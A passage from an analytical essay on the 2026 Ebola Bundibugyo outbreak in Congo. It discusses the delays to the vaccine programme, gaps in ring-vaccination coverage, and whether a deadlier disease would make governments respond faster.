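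CEPI describes other delays that had little to do with science. Laboratories had blood samples from Ebola survivors, which they needed to measure immune responses, but they had to arrange permits and agreements before moving the samples across borders. The Pandemic Agreement's annex is meant to solve a similar problem. Money was also short, and in August CEPI wanted another $128 million to keep its vaccine program on schedule.

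Preparation would have been cheap by comparison. CEPI promised up to $8.6 million for the Oxford vaccine, according to ASCP's *CEPI To Donate Around $60M To Moderna, Others To Develop Ebola Bundibugyo* (2026). A small trial before the outbreak might have saved most of the 129 days between the first injection and the efficacy trial. But funders would have had to pick Bundibugyo from a long list of rare viruses, and one vaccine per virus family is evidently not enough. A better forecast could have helped them choose, though the choice would have mattered less with a larger budget.

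A finished vaccine would still have depended on ordinary public health work. The investigators use ring vaccination, which means vaccinating people who have been in contact with each patient. Benin Web TV's *Ebola Bundibugyo in the DRC* (2026) reports that on 3 August, health workers had seen only 78.4% of the 18,243 contacts on their lists, against a goal of 95%. If a vaccine had been 90% effective and every contact they saw had accepted it in time, it would have protected about 71% of the people listed. Many others were on no list, since AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that new cases were still appearing among people nobody was monitoring.

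### Would a deadlier disease make governments faster?

Governments might act much faster against a disease that killed a third or half of the people it infected, and regulators would have good reason to accept less safety data. A vaccine trial of 300 people with no deaths can rule out only a risk of death above about 1%, which is far from good enough for a young adult facing COVID-19. But if a disease kills half of those infected and a person has a one-in-ten chance of catching it, their risk of death is 5%. A vaccine that halved that risk would be worth taking even if it killed one person in 100.

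The Ebola outbreak offers some support for this. At the end of July, WHO's vaccine advisers did not recommend using Ervebo outside research. By 20 August they had recommended it for health workers and others on the front line, and WHO announced 50,000 doses for them and 20,000 for the trial (Tasamba (2026), in *DR Congo to get 70,000 Ebola vaccines to contain outbreak*). Nobody yet knew whether Ervebo worked against Bundibugyo, but 2,476 people had died.

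Lethality alone doesn't guarantee a fast response, though. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa was also extremely deadly, and IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast* reports that the virus had been spreading for eight months before WHO declared an international emergency. In 2026, WHO declared one within three days of Congo's announcement. Experience and preparation explain that difference better than fear does. Fear also didn't raise enough money. African and international health agencies asked for $518 million for the response and had received $333 million by late August. Governments might pay more readily if a disease were spreading in their own capitals, as they did in 2020.

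A very deadly disease would also slow some steps. No ethics committee would allow a challenge trial without a reliable treatment, so investigators would have to wait for natural infections. Factory workers, nurses and truck drivers might stay at home, and frightened people might hide their illness. In Congo on 3 August, 30 of the 44 deaths confirmed in the previous day had occurred outside treatment centers. Patients outside these centers can infect their families.

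How fast the disease spreads matters at least as much. Confirmed Ebola cases rose from 5,208 on 20 August to about 12,100 on 30 November, doubling roughly every 12 weeks. Health workers still had time to learn and change their plans while the outbreak grew. WHO announced the Ervebo doses 97 days after Congo declared the outbreak. In that time, cases of a disease that doubled every four days would have doubled 24 times.
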